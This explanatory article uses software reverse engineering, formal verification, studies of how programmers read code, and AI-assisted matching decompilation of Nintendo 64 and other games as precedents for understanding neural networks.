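# Software reverse engineering and program verification as precedents for understanding neural networks

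## What does it mean to understand a program that someone else wrote?

Reverse engineering means studying a finished product to work out its design and how it operates. Program verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program will do. Engineers use both when they must repair, certify or defend software that they did not write, which is now the usual case. Banks, hospitals and air forces run on programs they bought from vendors, who built them largely from components that other people wrote.

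AI researchers look to this record because a trained neural network also reaches its users in working form but without a readable account of how it works. Chris Olah, a founder of research into the inner workings of such networks, has compared a network's learned numbers to a compiled program. Software engineers have already learned how much reading, testing and proof can establish about programs of many sizes, and how much effort each method takes.

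### From source code to binary

People write a program as source code, which is text in a programming language, with names and comments to help other people understand it. A processor cannot run that text, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, a long sequence of machine instructions. Each instruction does something tiny, such as fetching a number from memory or jumping to a different instruction when one number exceeds another. Many vendors ship the binary without the source code.

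The routine below, written in C, sorts a list of game scores in ascending order. It works the way many people sort a hand of cards, by taking the next card and sliding it left past every larger one.

```
/* Put the scores in order before printing the league table. */
void sort_scores(int score[], int count) {
    for (int i = 1; i < count; i++) {
        int current = score[i];
        int j = i;
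        while (j > 0 && score[j-1] > current) {
            score[j] = score[j-1];
            j = j - 1;
        }
        score[j] = current;
    }
}
```

A compiler keeps only what the processor needs. It drops the comment, along with names such as `score` and `current` unless the programmer asks it to keep the names for debugging. The type `int`, which shows that each score is a whole number, survives only indirectly, in instructions that typically load four bytes at a time and compare them as signed numbers. The binary doesn't record that the numbers are scores, or that somebody wanted them in order for a league table. An engineer who has only the binary finds an unnamed routine that takes an address and a number and moves values around in memory, and has to infer what the programmer intended.

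Source code can also mislead. Ghormley, Amon and colleagues (2025) treat it as a statement of what the developers intended, and say the most reliable answers come from the executable that will run. Their study for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, *The National Need for Software Understanding*, includes the example of the network-management company SolarWinds. Intruders swapped source files during compilation, so the company signed and shipped a product containing code its developers had never written.

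A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not want, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. The sorting routine could contain a vulnerability because it has no way to check `count`. If another part of the program lets an outsider set `count` to 1,000 for a list of ten scores, the routine will rearrange 990 values that belong to something else. Whether the routine is at fault depends on the specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. If the specification requires the caller to supply the true length, the routine is not at fault. Most programs have no specification, and people then disagree about what counts as a fault. Ghormley and colleagues point out that remote tracking of a phone is a feature to a company with a fleet of vehicles but may be a vulnerability to a private person.

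Having the source code, or even having written it, does not guarantee understanding. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a software-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients. The developers reviewed the design and the code and could not see how the overdoses had happened. In 1986 the machine's technical support supervisor wrote that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the damage. More patients died before the developers found the errors.

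### Four results that all go by the name of understanding

Ghormley and colleagues define understanding a program as knowing enough about its possible behaviour to answer the questions that the person in charge needs answered, such as whether it contains a backdoor (a hidden way in) or under what conditions it might switch on the microphone. That knowledge must come from the program itself, not from the vendor's documents or assurances. The definition is sensible, since nobody knows everything about a large program, but it leaves open what form an answer takes. Engineers have settled for at least four quite different things: a reproduction of the program, an explanation of it, a proof of one property, and a proof that it meets a full specification. The sorting routine is small enough to show how much these differ.

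The strictest form of reproduction is matching decompilation. Decompilation means reconstructing readable source code from a binary, and in the matching kind the engineer revises that code until it compiles to exactly the original bytes. An engineer could do this for the sorting routine, instruction by instruction, without realizing that it sorts. The copy would also contain every fault of the original.

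An explanation is an account of how the program works that a person can follow, like the comparison with a hand of cards. This is probably what most people mean by understanding, but it is a less strict standard than it feels. If the `>` between the two scores is changed to `>=`, the comparison with cards still seems to fit, and a list of bare scores comes out the same as before. But in a version that moves players' names along with their scores, tied players now come out in reverse order. Few readers would predict that from the explanation. They also couldn't rebuild the original bytes from it, because many slightly different programs fit the same description.

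Now suppose an engineer wants to prove only that the routine never reads or writes outside the list, assuming `count` is correct. The counter `i` stays below `count`, `j` starts at `i` and only decreases, and the test `j > 0` stops the routine before it can look past the start. Every position it touches is therefore inside the list. This proof doesn't depend on how the routine orders the scores, so it would hold unchanged if the comparison were reversed to sort downwards, and even a routine that did nothing would satisfy the property.

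A full specification of sorting requires more: the routine must finish, no score may then be larger than the one after it, and every value must occur exactly as often as it did at the start. Without the last requirement, a routine that overwrote the whole list with zeros would meet the specification. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. A program has functional correctness if it behaves exactly as its full specification requires on every input. The proof here relies on a statement that is true at the start of each round: the first `i` scores are in order, and they are the same scores that were originally in those places. This is true when `i` is 1 because a single score is always in order. Each round inserts one more score in order and loses none, so the statement also holds for the next `i`. When `i` reaches `count`, the statement covers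 the whole list.

Someone who accepts this theorem without reading the proof learns nothing about how the routine works or what its bytes are, because every correct sorting program satisfies the same specification. The theorem also doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as speed. Given a million scores in descending order, this routine makes about 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort needs at most about 20 million. Both are functionally correct. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, an article about a verified operating-system kernel, makes the general point that functional correctness does not make the specification a good one, and that no proof can show that a specification captures everything people expect of a program, because those expectations are informal. A full proof does guarantee every property that follows from the specification, so engineers can reason about the program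 from the specification without reading the code.

How much of a program someone needs to understand depends on the task. Ghormley and colleagues separate tasks that require finding anything relevant from tasks that require finding everything relevant. An analyst screening suspicious files can reject one at the first malicious instruction, so an explanation of a small part of the program is enough. Someone who must certify that a control system has no remote kill switch cannot overlook any path, so even a good partial explanation is not enough.

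### How large programs are

Engineers usually measure a program's size in lines of source code. An operating system is the program that controls a computer's resources, and all other programs depend on it. Its kernel is the part that runs with the processor's full privileges, and a microkernel is a kernel reduced to the minimum. The microkernel seL4, the first operating-system kernel with a proof of functional correctness, is relatively small by line count.

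| Program | Lines of source code | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 to 12,000 | Heiser |
| Toyota vehicle software that NASA engineers examined for faults | more than 280,000 | Ghormley and colleagues |
| Automated Transfer Vehicle, a European cargo spacecraft | about 1 million | Ghormley and colleagues |
| Linux | about 40 million | Heiser |
| All the software in a modern car | hundreds of millions | Ghormley and colleagues |
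| Google's services together | more than 2 billion | Ghormley and colleagues |

The figures for cars and for Google come at least partly from a 2015 chart and are reliable only as orders of magnitude. Even so, program sizes vary enormously, and larger programs have more bugs. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines. At that rate, 40 million lines would contain 40,000 to 120,000 bugs. Heiser allows for some improvement in the past twenty years and says only that mainstream operating systems must contain thousands.

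Line count is still a rough measure. The sorting routine takes twelve lines as printed, and a programmer could fit it into two without changing the binary. The same job can also take very different amounts of code. For one Ethernet controller, the chip that connects a computer to a wired network, Heiser reports a driver of 569 lines in LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, and one of 4,775 lines in Linux. An engineer who has to understand how that chip sends a packet has about eight times as much code to read in Linux.

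A program's line count is also a poor measure of how many situations the program can get into. Ten scores of 32 bits each allow 2^320 different lists, roughly 2 × 10^96, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the same twelve lines handle all of them. The count also leaves out the compiler, libraries and operating system that even a tiny program depends on. And large programs contain less repetition than their size suggests. Fred Brooks, a software engineer whom Ghormley and colleagues quote, observed in 1986 that when programmers find two similar parts they merge them into one, so the parts that remain are all different. Reading a tenth of a program is therefore much less help in guessing the rest than seeing a tenth of a building's floors would be in guessing the others.

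### The software understanding gap

*Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (CISA, January 2025) argues that manufacturers build software well beyond their own ability to understand it, including AI systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the paper with the National Security Agency, the defence research agency DARPA and a research office of the Department of Defense.

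According to the paper, the people responsible for a weapon or a power grid currently cannot get thorough answers to questions about its software as quickly or with as much confidence as they need. They cannot adequately detect dangerous behaviour, accidental or planted, before a system goes into service. Instead they rely on vendors' assurances about secure development, lists of a product's components, and monitoring of the software as it runs, all of which the agencies consider useful but insufficient. In one of the paper's examples, twelve F-22 fighters were crossing the International Date Line in 2007 when an unexpected condition crashed an on-board computer, and navigation, fuel and communication systems failed.

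Ghormley and colleagues describe an official who asked for a check that several interconnected commercial applications were free of vulnerabilities, malware and backdoors, and set a deadline of less than a week. They write that a complete assessment of that scope typically takes several experts more than a year and still comes nowhere near a guarantee.

The evidence for the wider claim is weaker. Incidents show that particular programs surprised their owners, but the claim that the gap is growing, and at an accelerating rate, is a judgement. The Sandia study's graph of the gap is labelled conceptual in its caption and plots no data. The same study estimates that a tenfold to hundredfold improvement is possible. That may well be right, but the estimate is based on the opinions of specialists at a 2023 workshop rather than on measurement, and many of those specialists work for the laboratories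 and agencies that would do the research.

The agencies want a national effort, citing the Manhattan Project and the space race. They ask for procurement rules that reward software whose behaviour buyers can examine, the removal of legal obstacles to examining it, and shared analysis tools to replace the ones each agency now builds separately. They point to the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, with $11 billion for hardware research and $39 billion in incentives for factories, and say that software needs similar sums.

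The response so far has been modest. The paper was launched at a forum in March 2025. Ghormley and Harrison (2025), in *Software Understanding for National Security*, record broad agreement there between industry and universities, and a proposal for a new DARPA programme. They also note that the government's absence from the discussions mattered, particularly on procurement. Their slides distinguish forward understanding, building a system so that its makers can verify it, from reverse understanding, working out the behaviour of a system that already exists. Later in 2025, Butera and Lai wrote for CISA, in *Tackling the National Gap in Software Understanding*, that manufacturers should design software so that outsiders can analyse the finished product as well as the source code. They also invited specialists to help set research priorities.

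Practical work has also gone ahead, though it may owe nothing to the paper. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* is a set of projects, each lasting about 24 months, that test with every military service how much time and expertise formal methods (the mathematical techniques behind verification) require on working equipment. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced that the Air Force had chosen the MQ-9 Reaper drone. The trials address a real weakness. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) argue for these methods in an army article, *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA*, but concede that earlier successes were small in scale and that the services made little use of them.

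NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap*, a short article published in April 2026 under the same title as the paper, applies the paper to spacecraft, launch vehicles and ground systems. It warns that NASA's growing use of commercial and open-source software increases its exposure. The article takes the paper to imply that formal methods and advanced analysis are "essential, not optional". The paper is less firm, listing formal methods alongside AI and other suitable techniques. The article also calls for deep analysis of both NASA's own software and software from outside suppliers, but names no project, budget or deadline.

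## How do programmers find their way around code they did not write?

Reading the source code is the oldest way to understand someone else's program. Since around 1980, psychologists and software engineers have studied how programmers do it, in a field called program comprehension. Most give programmers a task on unfamiliar code, ask them to think aloud, and classify what they say. Others have used surveys, brain scanners and software that logs every click.

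Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, logged 78 professional developers on seven projects for two weeks, a total of 3,148 working hours. The developers spent 58% of that time on comprehension, 24% on navigation (searching, and clicking from file to file) and only 5% on editing code. The 58% depends heavily on how the researchers defined comprehension. Software can't log understanding directly, so they counted any pause of between one second and five minutes, even if the developer was daydreaming. They checked the method against screen recordings of only two people, and all 78 developers worked for two Chinese outsourcing companies. Two earlier studies, mostly of students, put the share at 35% and 70%, so comprehension clearly takes up much of the working day, but nobody has a precise figure.

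### Guessing downwards and building upwards

In 1983 Ruven Brooks (not the Fred Brooks quoted earlier) described program comprehension as guessing and checking. Von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995) summarize his model in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*. A reader starts with a hypothesis about the whole program, for instance that it manages a company's stock. If so, some parts of the code must record quantities and calculate costs, including overheads such as storage. The reader keeps breaking the hypothesis into smaller ones until they are specific enough to check against lines of code.

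Readers speed up the search by looking for what Brooks called beacons, which are familiar signs that code does a particular job. Swapping two values inside a loop, for example, suggests sorting. The score-sorting routine in the previous section shifts values along instead of swapping them, but its name would be just as good a beacon. A hypothesis fails if the reader can't find the code it predicts, if the same code fits a rival hypothesis, or if some code remains unexplained. Brooks based the model mainly on self-observation, and it works best for readers who already know what programs of that kind contain.

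The psychologist Nancy Pennington, in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986), starts from a fifteen-line program that calculates the average order for all of a company's clients and for those who ordered that month. A reader can describe those lines by their goals, by what happens to each piece of data, by the order in which the instructions run, or by the conditions that trigger each action. Each description makes some questions easy to answer and others hard. For example, a chart of what happens to the data immediately shows everything that affects the count of clients, but someone with a chart of the order in which instructions run has to search for it.

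Pennington tested 80 professional programmers on short programs and found that they organized what they remembered mainly by the order in which statements run, not by goals. In a second study, 40 of the same programmers studied and modified longer programs. They again grasped the running order first, though their task seemed to influence how they later thought about the program. According to Pennington, readers of new code build upwards by chunking, which means grouping a few statements under a label and then grouping the labels. Von Mayrhauser and Vans give the example of code that takes a job from a queue, runs it and removes it when its time is up. A reader may label this a "round-robin scheduler" and later group the scheduler under "process management". Readers tend to connect the code to the outside world last, for example by seeing that `pcboards = pcboards - sold` means that the stock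 of circuit boards has gone down.

Pennington treated a program as a kind of text and borrowed from research on how people read prose. Brain imaging suggests that the comparison has limits. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) scanned people as they worked out what programs would do. Twenty-four people read Python, and 19 read ScratchJr, a children's language made of pictures. Both groups showed strong activity in a network that people also use for logic, arithmetic and other demanding problems. The regions that process language responded weakly to Python and hardly at all to ScratchJr. However, the programs were tiny, and scans that show where the brain is active can't identify the reader's strategy.

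### One bug hunt, step by step

Von Mayrhauser and Vans concluded that programmers mix the two approaches. In their model, a reader works at three levels: the code itself, the algorithm it carries out, and the application it serves, such as banking or networking. The reader can start at any level and switch to another whenever that looks useful. For example, someone reading line by line may notice a beacon for sorting, guess that this part of the program ranks customers, and look for evidence. If they meet something unfamiliar, they may go back to reading line by line.

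In *Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software*, Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo (1999) watched four professionals work on real bugs in programs of at least 40,000 lines. Sessions typically lasted two hours. One man was tracking down a fault in a client-server system, in which programs on many machines send requests to a central one. He knew such systems well and had worked on this code before, but was new to Pascal, the language it was written in.

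He started at the level of the application, with the hypothesis that the server was mishandling addresses. He then made narrower guesses about which file was involved and where the error lay, and confirmed them by working out what particular procedures did. For roughly the first 50 steps he alternated between the application and the algorithms, and for the next 50 mostly between the algorithms and the code. Then he found that a variable held a truncated value, which puzzled him. He spent 104 steps on one hypothesis about the cause before abandoning it. Along the way he tested about two dozen smaller hypotheses about what variables contained, what procedures did and whether his tools were set up properly. Over the session he made 57 hypotheses, of which he confirmed 28, dropped 18 and found 11 to be wrong.

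A colleague with the opposite background had a harder time. He was an expert in Pascal but knew little about communication protocols, the subject of his program. Only 14% of his steps were at the level of the application, compared with 47% for the man with the server bug. He needed 55 steps to work out what one acronym meant, and his main hypothesis about the bug was wrong.

The four men switched levels 562 times in 1,485 steps, or about once every two or three steps. That fits the mixed model well, but the people who classified the steps had also devised the model, and they used its three levels as their categories. Vans had developed the model in *A multi-level code comprehension model for large scale software* from observations of only 11 maintenance engineers.

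### Reading what the task requires

Programmers who are changing a program leave most of its code unread, even when it is short enough to read in full. Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, asked 12 experienced programmers to modify a 636-line text formatter. On average they looked at a fifth of its procedures and less than a third of its lines. Nobody read much more than half. They never saw even a mention of 24% of the procedures, and the true share may be higher because they often skimmed.

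The programmers found their way around by guessing from names. Several who had found `putfoot`, which prints the footer of a page, correctly predicted a `puthead`. "You like to believe other programmers are rational," one said. (People who reverse engineer binaries usually have no names to guess from.) Most of the programmers' changes worked, but they missed some effects on distant parts of the program. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) had already warned that when the code for one intention is spread across several places, a maintainer who sees only one piece can easily misread it.

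The task was somewhat artificial because the programmers had to request the code one piece at a time and could not run it. Koenemann and Robertson think running it would have exposed most of the mistakes. An earlier experiment by Littman and colleagues, on a smaller program, found that systematic readers were about as common as selective ones and more successful at changing the code. However, *Comprehension of 'Large' Programs in the Context of a Program Maintenance Task* (1987) points out that careful line-by-line reading suits 20 lines but is impossible for a million.

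Selective reading can also be a sign of skill. In *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding* (2007), LaToza, Garlan and colleagues describe 13 developers who each spent three hours on the design of a 54,000-line program. The experts read no more of the code than the novices did, and skipped parts that novices wasted time on. They also fixed the cause of a design problem, while the novices treated its symptoms. Only three of the developers were experts, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

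Programmers look for different things as they get further into the code. In *Asking and answering questions during a programming change task*, Sillito (2006) observed newcomers to a medium-sized program and professionals working on their own code, and listed 44 types of question they asked. Sillito sorted the questions by how much of the program an answer involves. A programmer first needs a place to start, such as the code behind a particular button. The programmer then asks about that code's immediate surroundings, such as what calls it, and later about how a group of connected parts works together. The broadest questions are about how several such groups compare or relate, such as what a proposed change will affect. Sillito found that the tools of the time only partly helped programmers answer these questions.

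Selective reading suits someone who has a bug to fix, but not someone who must certify that a program contains no backdoor.

### What a team knows and the code does not record

Vans and colleagues recorded 206 hypotheses, of which 112 concerned what something was or did, 85 concerned how it worked, and only nine concerned why a programmer had written it that way. Yet when LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) surveyed developers at Microsoft for *Maintaining Mental Models*, 66% called understanding the rationale behind code a serious problem, a higher share than for any other difficulty on the list. These results are compatible because a programmer can check a guess about what a procedure does by reading or running it, but the code may contain nothing to confirm a guess about its author's reasons.

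Developers at Microsoft got answers about code from each other. LaToza and colleagues ran two surveys and interviewed 11 developers, who could describe their product's structure, history and unfinished work in detail without looking anything up, but had written down very little of it. They worked mostly in teams of two to four, and 92% reported a clear boundary between their team's code and other teams' code. Almost every team had a "historian", often its longest-serving member, whom the others asked about the code. Fewer than a fifth of those invited to each survey replied, and one company's habits may not be typical.

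One interviewee described tracing a web server's crash back through a series of objects to code that he neither understood nor owned. He knew which colleague was working on it, so he walked to that colleague's office and asked. He then made a change, found that it could not work, and returned to ask again. Developers rarely record what they learn from colleagues, so the next person with the same question has to start again. Some told LaToza and colleagues that they weren't sure enough of what they had learned to put it in a comment, or that signing the comment would make them look like the expert. Aranda and Venolia found that the histories of even simple bugs depended heavily on social and organizational knowledge.

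When the people who know a program leave, their knowledge goes with them. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, an understanding of how the program relates to the world and why each part is as it is. His chief example is a compiler that one group had written and another wanted to extend. The second group had the source code, ample documentation and advice from the first group, but still repeatedly ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length and proposed patches that would have spoiled the design. The first group saw these problems at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after new programmers had taken over without the first group's advice, Naur found that the original structure was still visible but that additions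 had made it ineffective.

Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild such a theory from the text and documentation alone, but programmers can still understand some orphaned programs well enough to rebuild them. Two of the developers whom Xia and colleagues interviewed had led projects to rebuild old systems with little or no documentation. Their teams read the source code and wrote the documents themselves, spending more than 90% of their time on comprehension. They may not have recovered the original reasons behind the code.

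Better comments and names should make code easier to understand, and most of the developers Xia and colleagues interviewed thought so. In one of the projects, a programmer had named five file readers `br1` to `br5`, and developers kept going back to check which was which. The experimental evidence is less clear. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* (2026) reports that the number of lines in a method (a named block of code) correlates strongly with the measures of comprehension that earlier researchers used, so some effects they attributed to style may be effects of length.

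### Working with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can answer many of the questions on Sillito's list within seconds and without interrupting a colleague. Few experiments have measured whether its users understand the code better.

In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025), 18 graduate students added features to an existing codebase with and without GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. With Copilot they worked faster and their code passed more tests, but their scores on questions about the codebase did not differ significantly. An experiment with 18 people could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

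In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers, most of them junior, tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. Those who used it scored lower on a quiz immediately afterwards, averaging 50% against the others' 67%, and were not significantly faster at the tasks. Users who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code, but they had chosen how to use it, so they may already have been keener to learn. The quiz also tested knowledge of a library after one short session, which is quite different from understanding a large codebase. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens to a team's shared knowledge after years of working with AI assistants.

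## Can a whole program be recovered from its binary?

Engineers built the first decompilers in the 1960s to move programs from one kind of computer to another. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) explains that a decompiler still can't generally recover the original source code, because compilation discards too much information. Decompilers are instead designed to produce a readable program that behaves the same way. Video game enthusiasts have achieved a stricter goal, called matching decompilation, for more than a dozen complete commercial games. It requires source code that compiles to the original bytes.

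### From machine instructions to readable code

Decompilation begins with disassembly, which translates each machine instruction into a line of assembly language. Translating one instruction is easy, but knowing which bytes are instructions is harder because a binary also contains data, often in the middle of the code. In GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, a programmer describes this problem in the 2001 Game Boy Advance game Klonoa: Empire of Dreams. The disassembler detected only 93 functions, the separate routines that make up a program. The programmer raised the total to 663 using an AI agent and Ghidra, a popular free decompiler. The game reaches about a fifth of these functions only through tables of addresses, so no instruction refers to them directly. A tool that mistakes such a table for code prints meaningless instructions and misses the functions listed in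 it.

The decompiler then works out the control flow, meaning the order in which the instructions can run. The source code's loops and `if` statements appear in the binary only as jumps. To recover them, the decompiler divides each function into stretches that always run from beginning to end, then maps the jumps between them. A jump back to an earlier stretch usually means a loop, and a fork whose branches rejoin usually means an `if`. Compilers can obscure these patterns when they make a program faster, for instance by repeating the body of a loop several times or inserting one function into another.

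Variables and types are harder to recover. A processor keeps the values in use in a few dozen slots called registers, and a compiler reuses the same register for many unrelated variables. The decompiler has to trace each value from its creation to its last use and infer its type from the instructions that handle it. Often several answers fit the same instructions. For example, a record of two whole numbers and a list of two whole numbers can compile to identical code. *Decaf* (2026) describes this many-to-one relationship as one of the main difficulties of decompilation.

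Finally, the decompiler prints its result as C, with placeholders such as `v1` in place of the original names. Researchers have applied machine learning mostly to this last stage. Of the 394 technical studies that Shimane and colleagues classified, 117 used it, chiefly to guess names, polish the output or translate a binary in a single step. The earlier steps still rely mostly on conventional analysis. The output is much easier to read than assembly, but *Echo* (Bi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) states that conventional decompilers fail in practice to produce code that both compiles and behaves like the original.

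### One function, from assembly to a match

Matching decompilation exposes such errors, because the compiled code then differs from the original. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, gives a short example from the racing game Snowboard Kids 2. These are the instructions that do the work, with explanations added:

```
      lh     a0, 0(a0)       # fetch the signed 16-bit number at address a0
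      slti   v0, a0, 4       # set v0 to 1 if the number is below 4, else to 0
      bnel   v0, zero, next  # if v0 is 0, skip the following line
      addiu  a0, zero, 4     # replace the number with 4
next: jal    func_80057564   # call another function and pass it the number
```

Six more instructions do housekeeping, such as saving the address to return to. The function fetches a number, raises it to 4 if it is lower, and hands it to another function, which has no name except its address. Suppose a volunteer understands all this but assumes that the number can't be negative:

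```
void func_800B0858(unsigned short *p) {
    if (*p < 4)
        func_80057564(4);
    else
        func_80057564(*p);
}
```

This is a near miss because the compiler fetches the number with `lhu`, the unsigned version of `lh`, which makes the instruction's first byte 94 instead of 84. The two versions do the same thing for any number from 0 to 32,767, so a tester who tried only ordinary values would notice no difference. But if the number is −1, the original passes on 4, while the near miss reads the same 16 bits as 65,535 and passes that on. Once the volunteer changes `unsigned short` to `short`, every byte matches. The C code contains two calls, which the compiler merged into one in the binary.

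Bi and colleagues report a real case of the same kind. Their decompilation system, Echo, reconstructed a function that counts the different letters in a text, but the reconstruction treated each character as signed where the original treated it as unsigned. A neural network repaired the code after receiving the difference between the assembly listings of the two versions.

Code can also behave correctly but fail to match the original binary, because the compiler put a value in a different register or swapped two instructions. Volunteers spend much of their time on differences like these.

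### How volunteers match a whole game

FanGamesDB's *How a game gets decompiled* (2026) explains that volunteers start by identifying the original compiler and its settings, since even correct C won't reproduce the original binary without them. Klonoa's release date of July 2001, for example, ruled out two popular compilers that appeared later. Many Nintendo 64 games were compiled with IDO, whose source code was never public and which ran only on machines that are now obsolete. To use it, volunteers had to reverse engineer parts of the compiler too.

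Next, a tool such as splat splits the binary into assembly and data files, which the project assembles back into an identical copy of the game. Volunteers then replace the assembly with C one function at a time, checking that the result stays identical to the original.

They share several tools for this. A decompiler called m2c produces a rough first draft of a function, and objdiff compares the compiled draft with the original, instruction by instruction. On the website decomp.me, volunteers can work on each other's attempts and see what percentage of each attempt matches the original. A permuter makes small random changes, such as reordering statements or adding a temporary variable, and can try millions of versions. It works best when a function is nearly finished. Until October 2026, the website decomp.dev published every project's progress, which helped keep volunteers going through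 years of slow work.

In May 2020 a Windows version of Super Mario 64 appeared with little warning, and *Beyond emulation* (2020) traced it to a years-long effort to decompile the game. Volunteers have since finished decompiling Ocarina of Time, Perfect Dark and the US version of Majora's Mask, which took more than three years. The times for other games come from Ernicke's *Mission erfüllt*, *Super Smash Bros. Melee est entièrement décompilé*, GamesRadar+ and Lewis's *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (2026). All six games below reached 100% decompilation.

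| Game | Size | Time taken | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenEye 007 | 208 source files | November 2016 to August 2026 | Ernicke |
| Super Smash Bros. Melee | — | six years or more, to September 2026 | *Super Smash Bros. Melee est entièrement décompilé* |
| Banjo-Kazooie | — | July 2022 to 2025 | GamesRadar+ |
| Snowboard Kids 2 | 2,995 functions | 596 days, to May 2026 | Lewis |
| Snowboard Kids | 2,145 functions | 84 days, to August 2026 | Lewis |
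| Pilotwings 64 | about 1,800 functions | 74 days | Lewis |

These are calendar times for hobby projects, which can stand idle for months, so they are a poor guide to the hours worked. Teams tend to be small. Lewis, who led the Snowboard Kids 2 project, credits four other people with significant contributions.

### What language models changed

The decompilation of Snowboard Kids 2 is well documented because Lewis wrote about it as he worked. A chart reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison shows the matched share of the code rising from 20% to 25% between early September and mid-November 2025, then to 45% by 2 December. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis attributes the faster rise to a script he had written that ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, unattended for eight hours or more at a time. The script picked the function that looked easiest,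 gave Claude one session to match it, and moved on whether or not Claude succeeded. Lewis estimated that Claude could eventually match about 79% of the functions.

Progress slowed at 58%. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis reports that he reached about 75% by choosing functions similar to ones already matched, so that Claude could use the matched ones as examples. He stalled again in January 2026 with 157 functions left. Those were about 5% of the game's functions, but they must have held roughly a quarter of its code.

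Size was one reason these functions were hard to match, and Claude gave up almost at once on those with more than 1,000 instructions. Functions that prepare graphics were also difficult, because the original programmers had written them with macros, a shorthand that expands into long calculations on individual bits, and the compiler had then rearranged the results. Mathematical functions caused trouble even when they were short. A volunteer can match a function without understanding it, but Lewis had the opposite problem with one function of just 86 instructions. He knew it computed an inverse square root, yet for months neither he nor Claude could find C code that compiled to the same bytes.

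The stall lasted only a few months, and the project reached 100% in May 2026. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, Lewis credits newer models and other volunteers, who mattered more to him than any model. He then matched the original Snowboard Kids in about a seventh of the time, partly because of AI, but also because he had nearly two years of experience by then and the game was smaller. Experts still had to step in for about 4.8% of the changes that produced a match. Lewis thinks a skilled human team can work just as fast, and cites Pilotwings 64. Conventional tools alone would not have got him far, since m2c exactly matched only 17 of the 1,830 functions he tried it on.

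A small experiment had a similar result. For GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*, a programmer took 60 functions of varying difficulty from two unfinished game projects and ran them through m2c, a permuter and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average the combination matched 74% of the functions, and it never matched 12 of them. The programmer allowed only twelve attempts per function, with tight time limits, and newer models would probably do better. When the same programmer wrote about decompiling Klonoa, they had matched 51% of its code. By November 2026, Read Only Memo, a newsletter about old games, listed Klonoa among games with at least 99% of their code decompiled.

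Four famous games reached 100% decompilation within six weeks in August and September 2026: GoldenEye 007, Melee, the original Super Smash Bros., and Super Mario Galaxy. Kerns (2026) reported the original Super Smash Bros. result in August in *Super Smash Bros. is ready for its unofficial Android port*. AI deserves only part of the credit, because many of the recent successes built on five or six years of volunteers' work, with AI largely completing the final part (TechSpot, *Decompilation on Steroids*).

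Many volunteers did not welcome the change. In October 2026 the administrator of decomp.dev, who uses the name Encounter, closed the site. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Encounter accepted that AI speeds up decompilation, but complained that the public progress counts had become "a hollow numbers game" and that people were copying unfinished projects and having AI complete them, with little effort to contribute to the originals.

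### What a match establishes

If a reconstructed program compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original binary, a programmer can know that it is faithful without analysing its behaviour, because identical bytes behave identically on the same machine. Without an exact match, equivalence is harder to establish. Bi and colleagues note that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave identically, and tests cover only some inputs.

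A match guarantees only what the comparison checks. Many tools compare one function at a time and ignore addresses, which shift as the code around them changes, so a function that calls the wrong function can still pass. tangOS decomps, a group working on Super Mario 64 DS, therefore uses a further check that rebuilds the final addresses. The Melee project meets the strictest standard, since its code compiles to a file identical to the game's main program file. Percentages also depend on what a project counts. The tangOS group has matched about 98% of the functions in Super Mario 64 DS but only about 91% of the bytes of code, presumably because the unmatched functions are longer than average.

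A match keeps the original's bugs and leaves names and purposes unknown. The bytes of the function above don't reveal why the number has to be at least 4. When Snowboard Kids 2 reached 100%, many of its functions still had machine-generated names, and most of the graphics and sound files were still undeciphered blocks of data. Gaming Reinvented's *Super Mario Galaxy 100% Decompiled* (2026) went too far in taking that game's 100% to mean that "the entire game is now understood". Lewis discovered an unknown cheat code in Snowboard Kids 2 only when he set out to document how the cheat system worked. On Klonoa's screen for deleting saved games, an AI agent came across a minigame that had apparently gone unnoticed for 25 years. Both secrets were harmless, but a backdoor could stay hidden in matched code in the same way.

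Some matching code is also so unnatural that it is little help in understanding the program. Permuters add loops that run only once, or reuse one variable for unrelated things, because the compiler then happens to choose the right registers. Some projects insert assembly instructions into the C for the same reason. At the extreme, a C file that just wrapped the original assembly would match perfectly. Lewis thinks ugly matches are hardly more useful than assembly to someone who wants to understand or change a game. He tries to write what a programmer in the 1990s would plausibly have written.

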